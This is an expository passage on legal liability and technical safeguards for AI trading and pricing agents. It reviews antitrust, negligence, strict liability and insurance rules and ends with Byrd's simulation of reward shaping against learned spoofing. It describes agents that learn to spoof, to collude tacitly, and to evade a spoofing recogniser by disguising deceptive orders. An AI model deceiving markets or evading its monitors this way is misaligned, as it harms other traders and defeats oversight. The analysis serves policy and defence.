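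California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It also prohibits coercing someone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. A separate provision makes state antitrust lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to set out facts that tend to exclude independent action.

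Suppose two Californian petrol stations subscribe to the same learning software, which reads both stations' posted prices. AB 325's definition seems to cover the software, even though the prices are public. But a court would still need proof of a conspiracy or coercion, such as the supplier penalising stations for overriding its recommendations. If the stations used unrelated programs that learned the same behaviour, AB 325's new prohibitions would not apply.

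British guidance puts more emphasis on what firms ought to know. The CMA's *Pricing algorithms and competition law* (2024) states that "not knowing what an algorithm is doing is no excuse". A firm may break the law if it could reasonably foresee that a price recommendation draws on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody told it. CMS's *Collaborating with competitors?* reports that the authority's August 2023 guidance had already confirmed that firms involved in illegal pricing remain liable even if an algorithm set the price.

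These warnings assume that there is already an illegal practice, so they cover less than they seem to. In the authority's best-known case, two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used software to carry out the agreement. One company paid a fine, and its managing director was disqualified from running any British company for five years. The sellers committed the offence by agreeing, and using software did not change it.

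In March 2026 the authority opened a newer investigation into the hotel groups Hilton, IHG and Marriott and the data company CoStar over the possible exchange of sensitive information through a shared tool. TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law* compares the investigation to a 2003 case in which the sportswear maker Umbro helped shops coordinate the price of football shirts. On that view, a software supplier can be liable for making collusion possible, just as a supplier of goods can.

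The CMA accepts that the British cartel ban applies to agents that learn to coordinate by themselves only if their conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. In a market investigation, however, it can impose remedies for coordination without establishing whether the firms had any understanding with each other. This suits tacit collusion better than a cartel case does, because the authority can change how the market works without finding a guilty party. The disadvantage is that firms have less reason to worry beforehand about how their agents behave.

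The EU may also be able to act under its rules on dominant firms, which don't require an agreement between firms. In September 2026 the European Commission adopted guidelines under which shared pricing algorithms can support a finding that several firms hold a dominant position together, according to *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an article on The Culled Criterion, a partly AI-written news site. Regulators would still have to show that the firms abused that position, and high prices alone have rarely been enough.

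### Whether the law should turn from intent to effect

Legal scholars saw the problem with intent requirements before learning agents were common. Gregory Scopino's *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (2015) warned that offences that depend on a trader's intent may not cover automated systems. In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), Yesha Yadav argued that the alternatives have problems too. Strict liability could punish firms for errors they cannot avoid, and negligence requires a standard of reasonable care that is hard to define for unpredictable programs.

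Gina-Gail Fletcher argued in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021) that firms have too little reason to prevent their algorithms from manipulating prices if regulators cannot prove intent, and that victims lose the same amount whether or not intent can be proved. Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl extended the criticism to self-learning systems in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), arguing that the opacity of these systems strains existing rules on manipulation and collusion in both Europe and America.

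Tom Lin argues, in an article summarised by The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, that market law was built for people with "discernable bad intentions". He proposes harsher penalties for financial firms' AI-related misconduct and leniency for firms that tried to prevent it, using a score like the one American judges use when sentencing companies. This would reward careful firms, but somebody would still have to prove the offence before the penalty could be adjusted.

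The main objection to effects-based offences is that honest and dishonest orders can have the same effect. Suppose a dealer who wants 5,000 shares places a large bid, and other traders raise their own bids. Bad news then arrives and the dealer cancels. Anyone who bought in the meantime paid more because of an order that disappeared, just as they would have if the dealer had been spoofing.

Even a fairly accurate test would flag many honest dealers. If 200 of a million large cancelled orders were deceptive, a test that flags 95% of deceptive orders and 1% of honest ones would flag 190 deceptive orders and 9,998 honest ones. Fewer than one in fifty of the flagged orders would be deceptive. Looking at patterns over thousands of orders would help a great deal, as Coscia's records show, but less so with an agent that cheats only occasionally.

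The intent requirement also protects traders from arbitrary prosecution. Coscia argued that the spoofing ban was too vague to distinguish his cancellations from everyone else's. Judge Ripple answered that prosecutors can bring charges only if they believe a jury will find that the trader intended to cancel the order when placing it. If Congress removed the word "intent" and changed nothing else, that answer would no longer hold, and a dealer who cancelled a large order could not know whether doing so was a crime.

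European experience suggests that the objection is weaker for fines than for prison. Dealers have continued to quote prices and cancel orders under Article 12, which requires no intent. But regulators choose which cases to bring, and they pay attention to signs that an order was never genuine, so purpose still matters to some extent when they decide whether a signal was false. It would be sensible to let regulators recover profits and impose fines without proving intent, but still require proof of intent for criminal charges.

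The counterfactual test falls between the two positions, because it would clear the honest dealer and catch the spoofing agent without requiring a guilty person. But it requires access to the agent, and somebody would have to pay for the experiments and decide which simulated market was realistic enough.

The economist Joseph Harrington made a comparable proposal for pricing in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). Harrington would prohibit the pricing algorithms themselves if they support high prices by rewarding and punishing rivals. Investigators could read an algorithm's code or feed it invented prices and watch how it responds, much as Calvano and colleagues did when they forced one agent to cut its price.

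This partly answers the old worry that no judge can order a seller to ignore its rivals. A judge could order a developer to retrain an agent without any record of past prices. In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, training agents this way removed most of the excess profit. But some legitimate pricing programs also match a rival's price cut, so the law would have to specify which responses count as punishment. A ban on punishment also would not cover the overcautious agents in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations, because their high profits came from biased learning.

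## Holding people liable without proving intent

A trader who overpaid because of a false bid may just want the money back, whether or not anyone at the fictional trading firm committed an offence. Civil courts can order compensation without proof of intent under several rules. Most of these rules developed around injuries and property damage, but people harmed in markets usually lose only money.

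American investors can sue for financial losses under securities law if they can prove scienter (a culpable state of mind), and buyers can sue a cartel for overcharging them if they can prove an agreement. A negligence claim requires neither, but courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses when the victim had no prior relationship with the defendant. The victims of an agent that learned by itself to mislead people may therefore have no claim.

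### Careless developers and deployers

To win a negligence case, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Liability falls on the party that was careless, whether it trained the agent or ran it.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a formula for reasonable care, in a case about a runaway barge. It is negligent to skip a precaution if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the accident it would prevent (P) times the loss the accident would cause (L). Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance of doing $1 million of harm this year, and a $5,000 test would prevent it. The expected harm is $20,000, so by this formula a firm that skips the test is negligent.

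Few cases about AI have reached the courts. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group promoting the use of English law for technology, published a non-binding statement on how existing law would apply to harm done by AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The fictional firm could hardly use that exception, since researchers had warned about learned spoofing for years. The exception would probably cover the more careful version of the firm, whose agent cost other traders $40,000 with a trick nobody anticipated.

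The duty of care is a bigger obstacle. In a 1973 English case, Spartan Steel, contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks. The owner recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal. It got nothing for the four more batches it could have melted if the power had stayed on, because that loss was purely financial. California's Supreme Court ruled similarly in 2019, rejecting negligence claims from businesses that lost customers after a gas leak drove residents out of the area.

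Judges make exceptions when one party has taken responsibility for another, as an adviser does for a client, but traders who meet anonymously in an order book have no such relationship. The judges' caution is understandable, because a moment's carelessness could leave a firm owing money to thousands of people it has never dealt with. A false price that lasts one second can affect everyone who trades in that second or later uses that price to value something else.

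Fraud claims cover financial loss, but they bring back the need to prove a state of mind. For a false statement by a chatbot, the Taskforce would require that the developer or user either intended the AI to produce the falsehood or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Taskforce's statement also leaves out competition claims and the economic torts, which are civil wrongs that protect people's business interests. The Taskforce concludes that English law can generally cope with harm from AI, but this conclusion is of little use to victims of market harm because the Taskforce did not consider the claims they would most likely bring.

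Claimants also have to prove causation. Freshfields notes that this may be difficult if nobody can show what an opaque system would otherwise have done. An expert could rerun a saved copy of the agent without the false bids, but would still have to guess how the rest of the market would have behaved.

English courts sometimes relax the test for causation when several parties contributed to one loss. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes a principle under which it can be enough that each party materially contributed to the damage, even if no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. The principle applies only to parties who each breached a duty of care. Selling shares after a 1% fall is not normally a breach of any duty, so the principle would not normally help the investor who lost everything when ten agents sold together.

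### The missing employee

If a human trader spoofs as part of the job, the firm is generally vicariously liable, meaning it has to compensate the victims even if its managers were careful and knew nothing. The claimant must prove that the employee committed a wrong closely connected with the job. If the wrong requires intent, the employee's intent is enough.

When the firm replaces the trader with an agent, that claim disappears. The Taskforce reasons that an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which somebody else could be vicariously liable. A firm could therefore reduce its liability by handing a trader's work to software that misleads people in the same way. Ayres and Balkin object to this kind of result because they think using an AI agent in place of a human one should not lower a person's duty of care.

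Two legal rules partly get around the problem. If an employee sets up an agent carelessly, that may itself be a wrong for which the firm is vicariously liable. An organisation also keeps some duties no matter who does the work. A hospital has to treat its patients safely, for example, and Mishcon de Reya reports the Taskforce's view that the hospital would probably be liable for harm caused by an AI even if it was not negligent in using the AI. A trading firm owes no comparable duty to strangers in the market, although a legislature could create one.

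British consumer law already comes close to holding businesses liable for their AI agents without proof of intent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed it. A business whose agent misleads customers about prices could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate them. But this guidance covers how a business treats its own customers, so it would not help a trader on the other side of an order book.

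Gervais and Nay propose a more general solution, a set of factors for courts to use in deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. A court could then hold the firm liable for a deceptive agent much as it would for a deceptive trader. The counterfactual test would be useful evidence. An agent that misled people because of a coincidence in its training data would be more like an employee who made an honest mistake.

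### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability, the claimant has to prove that the defendant's activity or product caused a harm the rule covers, but not that anyone was careless. The rule also determines who has to pay, often the manufacturer or the person who runs a dangerous activity.

In markets, harm is hard to define. If deployers had to pay for every loss, a shop whose pricing agent cut prices would have to compensate the shop next door. A rule against cancelling orders would catch an honest dealer who withdraws a bid after bad news. The rule would need to name a specific wrong, such as sending a false signal about demand, but deciding which signals were false would still involve disputes about purpose to some extent.

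The best-developed form of liability without proof of intent covers defective products. In Britain, this liability covers little AI because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 typically applies only when the AI is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The Law Commission is reviewing the rules. For now, the traders who lost $40,000 to the careful firm's agent would probably bear the loss themselves.

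The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further by including software and AI systems. *Liability for defective products* (2024), an official European Parliament summary, explains that the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers only damage to natural persons. A trading firm therefore cannot claim under it. The directive compensates injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, so someone whose defective AI assistant deleted their family photographs would have a better chance of compensation. A shopper who paid too much because of pricing agents cannot claim, because the recitals exclude pure economic loss as a ground for liability.

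The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have still required claimants to prove fault but made it easier to do so. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. This probably made little difference to victims of market harm, because the high-risk category mostly left out trading and pricing agents, and claimants would still have needed a national law that compensates financial loss.

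### Judging the agent by an objective standard

Where a rule requires proof that a human being acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the AI program acted reasonably. Where the rule for humans is already stricter than reasonable care, they would apply it unchanged. For example, an AI agent that manages a client's savings would have to meet the high standard of loyalty and care that the law expects of a human fiduciary.

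They describe three ways to hold people liable for harm done by a program. People who use it are liable for what it does on their behalf, as employers are for their staff. People who design, train or supervise it are liable for their own carelessness. People who host it for others are liable if a reasonable person would have known that it might cause harm. In retail trading, these could be the customer, the AI company and the broker respectively, and all three might be liable for the same false order.

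Ayres and Balkin would judge an agent's design by the risk-utility test from product liability, which weighs a design's risks against its benefits. A claimant might show that the developer could have penalised the agent for misleading orders without greatly reducing its honest profits. A warning alone would not excuse a bad design, which matters for brokers, who may be tempted to rely on disclaimers.

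Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner proposed something similar for American financial markets in December 2023. Their Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Congress did not pass, would have dropped the scienter requirement when AI broke securities law. A person would have been strictly liable unless they "took reasonable steps" to prevent the violation. Because a careful firm would have escaped liability, the rule was really negligence with the burden of proof on the defendant. That would still have helped victims considerably, because only the firm has the training records.

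An objective standard would treat firms that use agents more harshly than firms that employ people. A human trader who misleads others through honest carelessness has not committed fraud, but a firm whose agent does the same would be liable. Ayres and Balkin can reply that the intent requirement for people exists to protect human liberty. But a firm might then keep its human traders to benefit from that requirement, even if they mislead people more often than an agent would.

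Their own examples, defamation and copyright, are also easier than spoofing, because one can usually identify a false statement or a copied text without asking why the program produced it. A cancelled order looks the same whether it was honest or not, so the standard would have to cover what the firm did before the order, such as whether it checked if the agent's large bids were still profitable when nobody reacted to them. A court can decide whether a firm ran such a test without deciding what the agent intended.

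### How each rule affects a firm's decision

Liability also changes what firms do before any harm occurs. Suppose an agent earns its deployer $1.0 million and causes $1.5 million of harm to others. Precautions costing $0.3 million would cut the harm to $0.4 million. Society gains $0.3 million if the firm takes the precautions (1.0 − 0.3 − 0.4) and loses $0.5 million if it doesn't (1.0 − 1.5).

If victims have to prove intent and nobody intended the harm, the firm pays no damages whether or not it takes precautions, so it saves $0.3 million by skipping them. Under negligence, it pays for the harm only if it skips the precautions, which are clearly reasonable because they cost $0.3 million and prevent $1.1 million of harm. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm that occurs. The table, in millions of dollars, also shows a less profitable agent that earns $0.5 million but causes the same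 harm.

| Earnings | Rule | Firm's profit without precautions | Firm's profit with precautions | Firm's choice | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Intent | 1.0 | 0.7 | Deploy without precautions | −0.5 |
| 1.0 | Negligence | −0.5 | 0.7 | Deploy with precautions | +0.3 |
| 1.0 | Strict liability | −0.5 | 0.3 | Deploy with precautions | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | Intent | 0.5 | 0.2 | Deploy without precautions | −1.0 |
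| 0.5 | Negligence | −1.0 | 0.2 | Deploy with precautions | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | Strict liability | −1.0 | −0.2 | Do not deploy | 0 |

For the more profitable agent, negligence and strict liability lead to the same decision and differ only in who bears the remaining $0.4 million. For the less profitable one, a careful firm would not deploy the agent under strict liability. Under negligence it would, because it makes $0.2 million while strangers lose $0.4 million, even though the agent does more harm than good. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence encourages people to be careful in what they do, but not to do less of it. A court could in theory find that deploying the agent at all was negligent, and Ayres and Balkin do want the law to consider the choice to use AI. But a judge would then have to assess whether the agent's whole business was worthwhile, which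 the firm is usually better placed to do.

These figures assume that victims recover everything they lose. In markets they often won't, because 100,000 people who each lost $15 have little reason to sue, and many will never know. If victims recover only a share s of their losses, strict liability leads the more profitable firm to take precautions when

1.0 − 0.3 − 0.4s ≥ 1.0 − 1.5s

which means that s must be at least 27%. To keep the less profitable agent off the market, s must be at least 50%. Group lawsuits can raise the share, and American antitrust law lets victims of a cartel claim three times their loss, which offsets some of the claims that nobody brings. A regulator's fine can do the same.

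The example also treats the firm's earnings as a gain to society. This is reasonable if the agent gives clients a cheaper service. But much of a trading agent's profit may come from other traders' ordinary losses, which the law does not count as harm. If half of the $1.0 million came from such losses, society would lose $0.2 million even with precautions, yet strict liability would still allow the deployment.

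### Deployers that cannot pay

A firm that can't pay for the harm has little reason to prevent it. Suppose the more profitable agent belongs to a small company that has $0.1 million in the bank and pays out its profits to its owners as it earns them. Under strict liability, the company and its owners make 1.0 − 0.1 = $0.9 million without precautions and 0.7 − 0.1 = $0.6 million with them. So they skip the precautions, and the victims share $0.1 million in compensation for $1.5 million in losses.

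Retail customers often have the same problem. At Robinhood, the average agent account held less than $1,700 in late October. Most people have other assets, but few could pay for a serious market disturbance.

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to take precautions. An insurer that expects to pay $1.5 million without precautions and $0.4 million with them will charge at least those amounts. The company then loses $0.5 million without precautions and makes $0.3 million with them, as it would if it had enough money to pay for the harm itself. Britain already uses insurance this way for self-driving cars. The insurer compensates people injured in an accident and can then claim against the manufacturer if the manufacturer was responsible.

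Insurance works only if the insurer can tell which firms are careful. If it charges everyone $0.4 million, the company skips the precautions and the insurer loses $1.1 million. If it charges everyone $1.5 million, even careful firms stay out of the market. Insurers would therefore need access to training records and test results. They might eventually know more about how these agents fail than any single firm does.

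Crashes are harder to insure. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year and each pay a $10,000 annual premium. If the claims are independent, the insurer collects $1 million a year and has less than a one in 1,000 chance of facing more than five claims. If all the agents fail together, the insurer owes $100 million about once a century, in a year when it collects only $1 million. Agents with the same selling rules are closer to the second case. Liability policies also normally exclude harm that the policyholder intended. If courts treat an agent's functional intent as the firm's own, an insurer might refuse to pay the victims of a deceptive agent, so a law requiring insurance would have to address that exclusion.

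Another option is for the firm to deposit money before the agent starts trading. In the example, the deposit need not cover the full $1.5 million. If the firm can lose only its deposit, then with $0.7 million deposited it makes $0.3 million whether or not it takes precautions, so any larger deposit makes precautions worthwhile.

Rare disasters require a far larger deposit. Suppose the same average harm comes from a $40 million accident that has a 3.75% chance of happening without precautions and a 1% chance with them. With a $0.7 million deposit, taking precautions reduces the company's expected loss by only 0.0275 × $0.7 million, or about $19,000, but the precautions cost $0.3 million. The deposit would have to be about $11 million to make them worthwhile for the company. If tying up that much money costs 8% a year, the company pays roughly $0.9 million, which is more than the agent's profit,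 so it doesn't deploy a useful agent. Insurance is cheaper for this kind of risk because firms share it.

Some researchers want agents to provide security themselves. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents hold money and trade through blockchains, independently of any human owner. An agent without assets could stake its reputation, a score based on its past performance, and lose part of that score if it defaults. This might discourage an agent from cheating customers it may deal with again, but a lower score does not compensate anyone. The score would also reflect measures such as whether the agent finished a task on time and followed the system's rules. A spoofing agent might do well on these measures because the people it harms are not its customers.

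Xu also describes contracts written in software that hold a payment until the agent proves it has done the work. This suits calculations that a program can check. But no program can tell from the order book alone whether a cancelled bid was a lie, so somebody would still have to judge when to release money to the victims. Deposits do help when an agent's owner is hard to find, because someone else already holds the money. In the paper that Marginal Revolution quotes, Shruti Rajagopalan argues that the law should focus on enforcement rather than on making agents legal persons.

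### Dividing the cost between the parties

The victims of a $40,000 loss should not have to work out how much of it was the developer's fault. Courts often let them recover the whole amount from one liable party, which can then claim a contribution from the others. The contracts between developers, deployers and brokers usually determine who finally pays. These contracts cannot take away the claims of people who did not sign them, but they affect which party has a reason to prevent the harm.

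Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. For learned behaviour, the law may therefore change less than it seems to, because a firm can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would learn, or that the developer trained it badly. A Californian trader with a purely financial loss must also still overcome the 2019 ruling on negligence.

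Economists often suggest placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. When thousands of retail agents share a default selling rule, the developer is usually in that position. A customer who tells an agent to make money by any means possible should bear more of the cost, because the customer controls that instruction. The broker can refuse suspicious orders. The venue sees every order but not the training or instructions behind it, and if it had to pay for every deception, it would probably raise fees for everyone or exclude agents.

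In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) draws on agency law, the long-established rules for people who act on behalf of others. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves unclear which methods the user has authorised, when the agent should report back, and whether it may pass work to other agents. By default, the law requires a human agent to stay within their authority, be loyal, and keep the principal (the person they act for) informed. Courts could use similar defaults to divide the cost of harm done by an AI agent. The user would pay for harm from conduct the instruction reasonably covered, and the developer for harm from conduct that no reasonable user would have expected.

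Kolt warns that the usual ways of controlling human agents may not work for AI. An employer can offer staff bonuses, monitor them and dismiss those who misbehave, but a customer cannot change the reward a model learned from, or follow decisions that are hard to interpret and happen too fast. Agency law applies to AI only by analogy, because legal agency requires both sides to consent and software cannot. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal arrangements, including liability rules.

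Agency law is also weak when the victims are strangers to the firm. Its duties of loyalty and disclosure protect the principal from the agent, but a spoofing agent is already loyal to the firm that deploys it, and more loyalty would make the harm to others worse. Agency law protects outsiders by making the principal liable for the agent's wrongs, but English law does not extend that liability to software.

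British regulators have focused on keeping some person or company responsible. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October by the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, the regulators warned in a paper earlier that year that no British regulator would accept "my agent did it" as a defence. They also gave model providers a role in monitoring and emergency controls, and deployers the task of oversight during use.

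On 16 November the same four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect from firms that bring personal agents to market. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". A week later the financial regulator, the FCA, reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). By then the CMA had persuaded Meta to make the terms for its Muse agent fairer to consumers. Such pressure makes it harder for a supplier to push all the risk onto customers who know far less about the product.

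None of this sets each party's share of a loss. The duties regulators impose also fit companies better than private individuals. A person who lets an agent trade overnight has no senior managers to hold to account, so the broker is the obvious party for a regulator to question, even if the customer wrote the instruction.

### Whether liability would deter useful agents

Strict liability can deter firms from deploying agents that would benefit society overall. Suppose the less profitable agent also gives other traders $0.3 million of better prices. With precautions, society would then gain 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.4 = $0.1 million. The firm would still lose $0.2 million, because it pays for all the harm but can't charge for all the benefit, so it would not deploy the agent. Under negligence, it would. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on whether the benefits a firm can't charge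 for are larger than the harm that remains after reasonable precautions. Firms have a motive to overstate those benefits.

Supporters of strict liability can answer that when a firm is excused from paying for harm, the victims pay instead, and in effect subsidise the firm's innovation. If an agent benefits the public, a government could support it openly. This is a good answer for deception, where the benefits to outsiders are hard to see. It is less convincing for agents that quote prices to other traders, because trading could become more expensive for everyone if those agents withdrew.

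A more practical objection is that lawyers and expert witnesses may cost more than the loss in a small case. Audits and insurance also strain a start-up more than a bank. Generous compensation could make victims careless, since a trader who automatically believes every social media post would have less reason to stop. The Taskforce would let courts reduce damages when claimants contributed to their own loss, particularly in commercial cases. This seems sensible for professional traders but harsh on shoppers.

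Strict liability is hard to defend for crashes. When the ten agents all sold at a 1% fall, they pushed the price down by a further 5%, which reduced the value of $1 billion of shares by $50 million. Divided equally, the liability would be $5 million per agent, possibly more than the value of the shares each one sold. A firm facing that bill might refuse to sell when its clients needed cash, or refuse to trade at all. A court would also have to decide whether people who held their shares until the price recovered had lost anything.

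## Limits built into the agent

A firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to change its agent before anyone sues. The agent at the fictional trading firm learned to place false bids because they earned more than honest trading. Its developer can make such bids earn less, or remove the actions the agent needs to place them. If the agent is a language model, the developer can also train it on the rules human traders must follow.

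### Teaching an agent not to spoof

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tests whether changing the reward would be enough by simulating a market in one share with about a thousand traders. Half bid and offer at random around a private estimate of the share's value. Nearly all the rest buy below their own estimate and sell above it. The last ten are fast traders who use the order book to predict the next price move, so they are the ones a false order can fool.

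Byrd first wrote a program that buys shares and then spoofs on purpose to sell them at a higher price. Byrd recorded every trader's orders and cancellations, cut the records into sequences of 20 actions, and trained a neural network to recognise the spoofer's sequences. The network is given whole sequences because each action is harmless by itself. It returns a number between 0 and 1, and a high number means the sequence resembles spoofing. On data it had not seen, it missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 of about 500,000 others.

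Byrd then replaced the program with a Q-learning agent that could buy, sell, bid just below the best price, cancel or wait. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small cost for each order. With nothing to discourage it, the agent learned to spoof.

There are two ways to use the recogniser against this. In the first, the agent's reward for a profitable trade becomes

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

where r is the original reward and Θ is the recogniser's number for the agent's last 20 actions. A $100 profit counts in full if Θ is 0, but as only $10 if Θ is 0.9. The second method leaves the reward alone. Before each choice, the program works out what Θ would be after every possible action, and makes the agent less likely to pick the actions that look like spoofing.

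The table shows daily averages. The last column is the loss of an average order-book trader, leaving out the fastest one.

| Trader under test | Θ | Its profit | Order-book trader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program | 0.000 | $517 | $1,654 |
| Spoofing program with fixed rules | 0.842 | $48,627 | $158,853 |
| Learning agent, profit only | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Learning agent, changed reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
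| Learning agent, changed choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

Both methods cut the recogniser's average score by at least 90% and the agent's profit by about two thirds. They also ended the unguided agent's rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when somebody filled its false bids. Byrd concludes that the guided agents earn a good profit without spoofing.

The last column makes that conclusion doubtful. With a guided agent in the market, order-book traders lost about fifty times as much as with the honest program, and more than half as much as with the program written to spoof. The guided agents may still spoof occasionally, or they may have found another way to mislead traders that the recogniser doesn't register. The experiment doesn't show which, because Byrd counts behaviour as spoofing only if the recogniser's number is high. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance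 can discourage only what the recogniser detects.

The recogniser's task was also easy. It needed only two facts about each action, whether it was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling. In a real market, honest dealers cancel orders all day, so a recogniser using only those two facts would probably raise many more false alarms.

### How large the penalty has to be

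Multiplying the reward by 1 − Θ can remove a profit but cannot turn it into a loss. In the earlier example, the false order gained the agent $10 more than an honest purchase. If the recogniser flags half of these orders and removes the gain each time, the tactic still gains the agent $5 more on average, so the agent will keep using it.

The developer can subtract a penalty F from the reward instead. If the recogniser flags a share p of false orders, the tactic is worth 10 − pF, which is negative when F is more than 10/p. If the recogniser flags half of them, the penalty must exceed $20.

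If the recogniser also flags 5% of honest orders by mistake, a $20 penalty amounts to an expected $1 (0.05 × $20) per honest order. An agent that earns 60 cents on a typical honest quote would then stop quoting, and other traders would lose a willing buyer or seller. A better recogniser would lower the expected penalty by flagging fewer honest orders and by catching more false ones, which allows a smaller penalty. If it caught 90% of false orders, a penalty just above $11 would be enough, and the expected penalty per honest order would be about 56 cents even if it still flagged 5% of them.

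The penalty only has to exceed the agent's gain, which may be far smaller than the harm to others. In Byrd's simulation, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day to the unguided agent's spoofing, while the agent made about $62,000. Most of the money went to the thousand other traders. A deployer who gave up the agent's whole profit would have repaid less than a hundredth of the losses, so prevention is worth more in such a market than compensation out of the gains.

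### What the recogniser misses

A learning agent tries variations, and some of them will get past the recogniser. Suppose five small bids, left open a few seconds longer, fool fewer traders than one large bid and gain only $6, but the recogniser flags them 5% of the time. With a $25 penalty, the large bid is worth 10 − 12.50 = −$2.50 and the small bids are worth 6 − 1.25 = $4.75, so the agent switches to the small bids. Its training has selected for deception that looks honest, even though the agent has no notion of hiding anything.

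A higher penalty would not help here. It would have to exceed $120 to make the small bids unprofitable, and because the recogniser flags honest orders just as often, they would also lose $6 each on average. The developer has to retrain the recogniser with examples of the new tactic. Byrd cites a 2020 experiment by Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman in which two neural networks competed, one learning to disguise spoofing as ordinary trading and the other learning to detect it.

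Byrd suggests using several recognisers at once and thinks regulators could recommend or require this. Developers would be wise to keep at least one of them out of the reward. The agent gets no practice at evading a recogniser that never affects its training, so if that one starts flagging orders that the others pass, the developer knows the others have missed something.

In a simulator, the developer could also remove the gain from false bids without having to recognise a pattern in them. The simulator would run each trade twice, the second time hiding from other traders any order that the agent went on to cancel, and would base the agent's reward on the price in the second run. A false bid would earn nothing however the agent disguised it, because its profit comes entirely from other traders' reactions. An honest dealer who cancels after bad news would normally lose little. This method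 turns the counterfactual test for intent into a training rule, but it works only if the simulated traders react much as real ones do.

### Penalties for side effects

When harm is a side effect, there is no gain from it to remove. The general remedy in AI safety research is to charge the agent for changing its surroundings. The usual illustration is a robot that knocks over a vase because its reward depends only on carrying a box across the room. The designer cannot list everything the robot might break, so the reward becomes

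r − λ × (difference between what happened and a baseline)

where λ is a weight that sets how much a given change costs. If λ is too small, the robot still breaks the vase. If it is too large, the robot stands still.

For the vase, the baseline is a room with the vase intact. Choosing a baseline is much harder in a market, where every trade moves prices. For example, an agent's sale might lower a price by 3 cents while bad news lowers it by another 10.

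- If the baseline is the price before the sale, the agent pays for a change of 13 cents, most of which it did not cause. Worse, it has a reason to buy shares after bad news just to hold the price up, which would itself be manipulation.
- If the baseline is the price without the sale, the charge covers the right 3 cents. But nobody can observe that price, so the developer has to estimate it. The charge also falls on a pension fund's legitimate sale.
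- If the baseline is the price after a careful sale, spread over the day, which would have cost 2 cents, the agent pays for only the extra cent. This would have discouraged the fund company's program in the 2010 flash crash. Somebody still has to decide what counts as careful.

It also matters when the agent's impact is measured. An agent penalized for its impact on the price at the end of the day could push the price back just before then, causing a second distortion to hide the first.

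Even a good baseline doesn't prevent harm that many agents cause together. Suppose that investors who borrowed to buy shares are ruined once the price falls by 5%. In the earlier threshold example, bad news lowers the price by 1%, and each of the ten agents lowers it by another 0.5% when it sells. With one sale the price falls by only 1.5%, which ruins nobody, so a sensible developer sets a small penalty or none. If all ten developers reason this way and their agents all sell, the price falls by 6%. Measuring each agent's effect against the price without its own sale doesn't help, because the bad news and the other nine sales already lower that price by 5.5%, enough to ruin the investors. A penalty large enough to stop all ten agents would also stop one from selling when the others don't, and no agent can predict whether the others will sell. A developer that supplies all ten can train them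 together and penalize them for the total fall, or vary their selling rules. Ten separate developers would have to cooperate to do either.

### Removing actions

If breaking a rule carries only a penalty, an agent will break it whenever the gain is large enough, so a hard constraint removes the option altogether. Byrd also trained an agent that could only buy immediately, sell immediately or wait. It could not leave an order open or cancel one, so it could not spoof. It made $405 a day and lost money on only one day in 20. The guided agents earned 50 times as much, but if they were still misleading other traders, the restricted agent's profit is the better measure of what an honest learner could make in that market.

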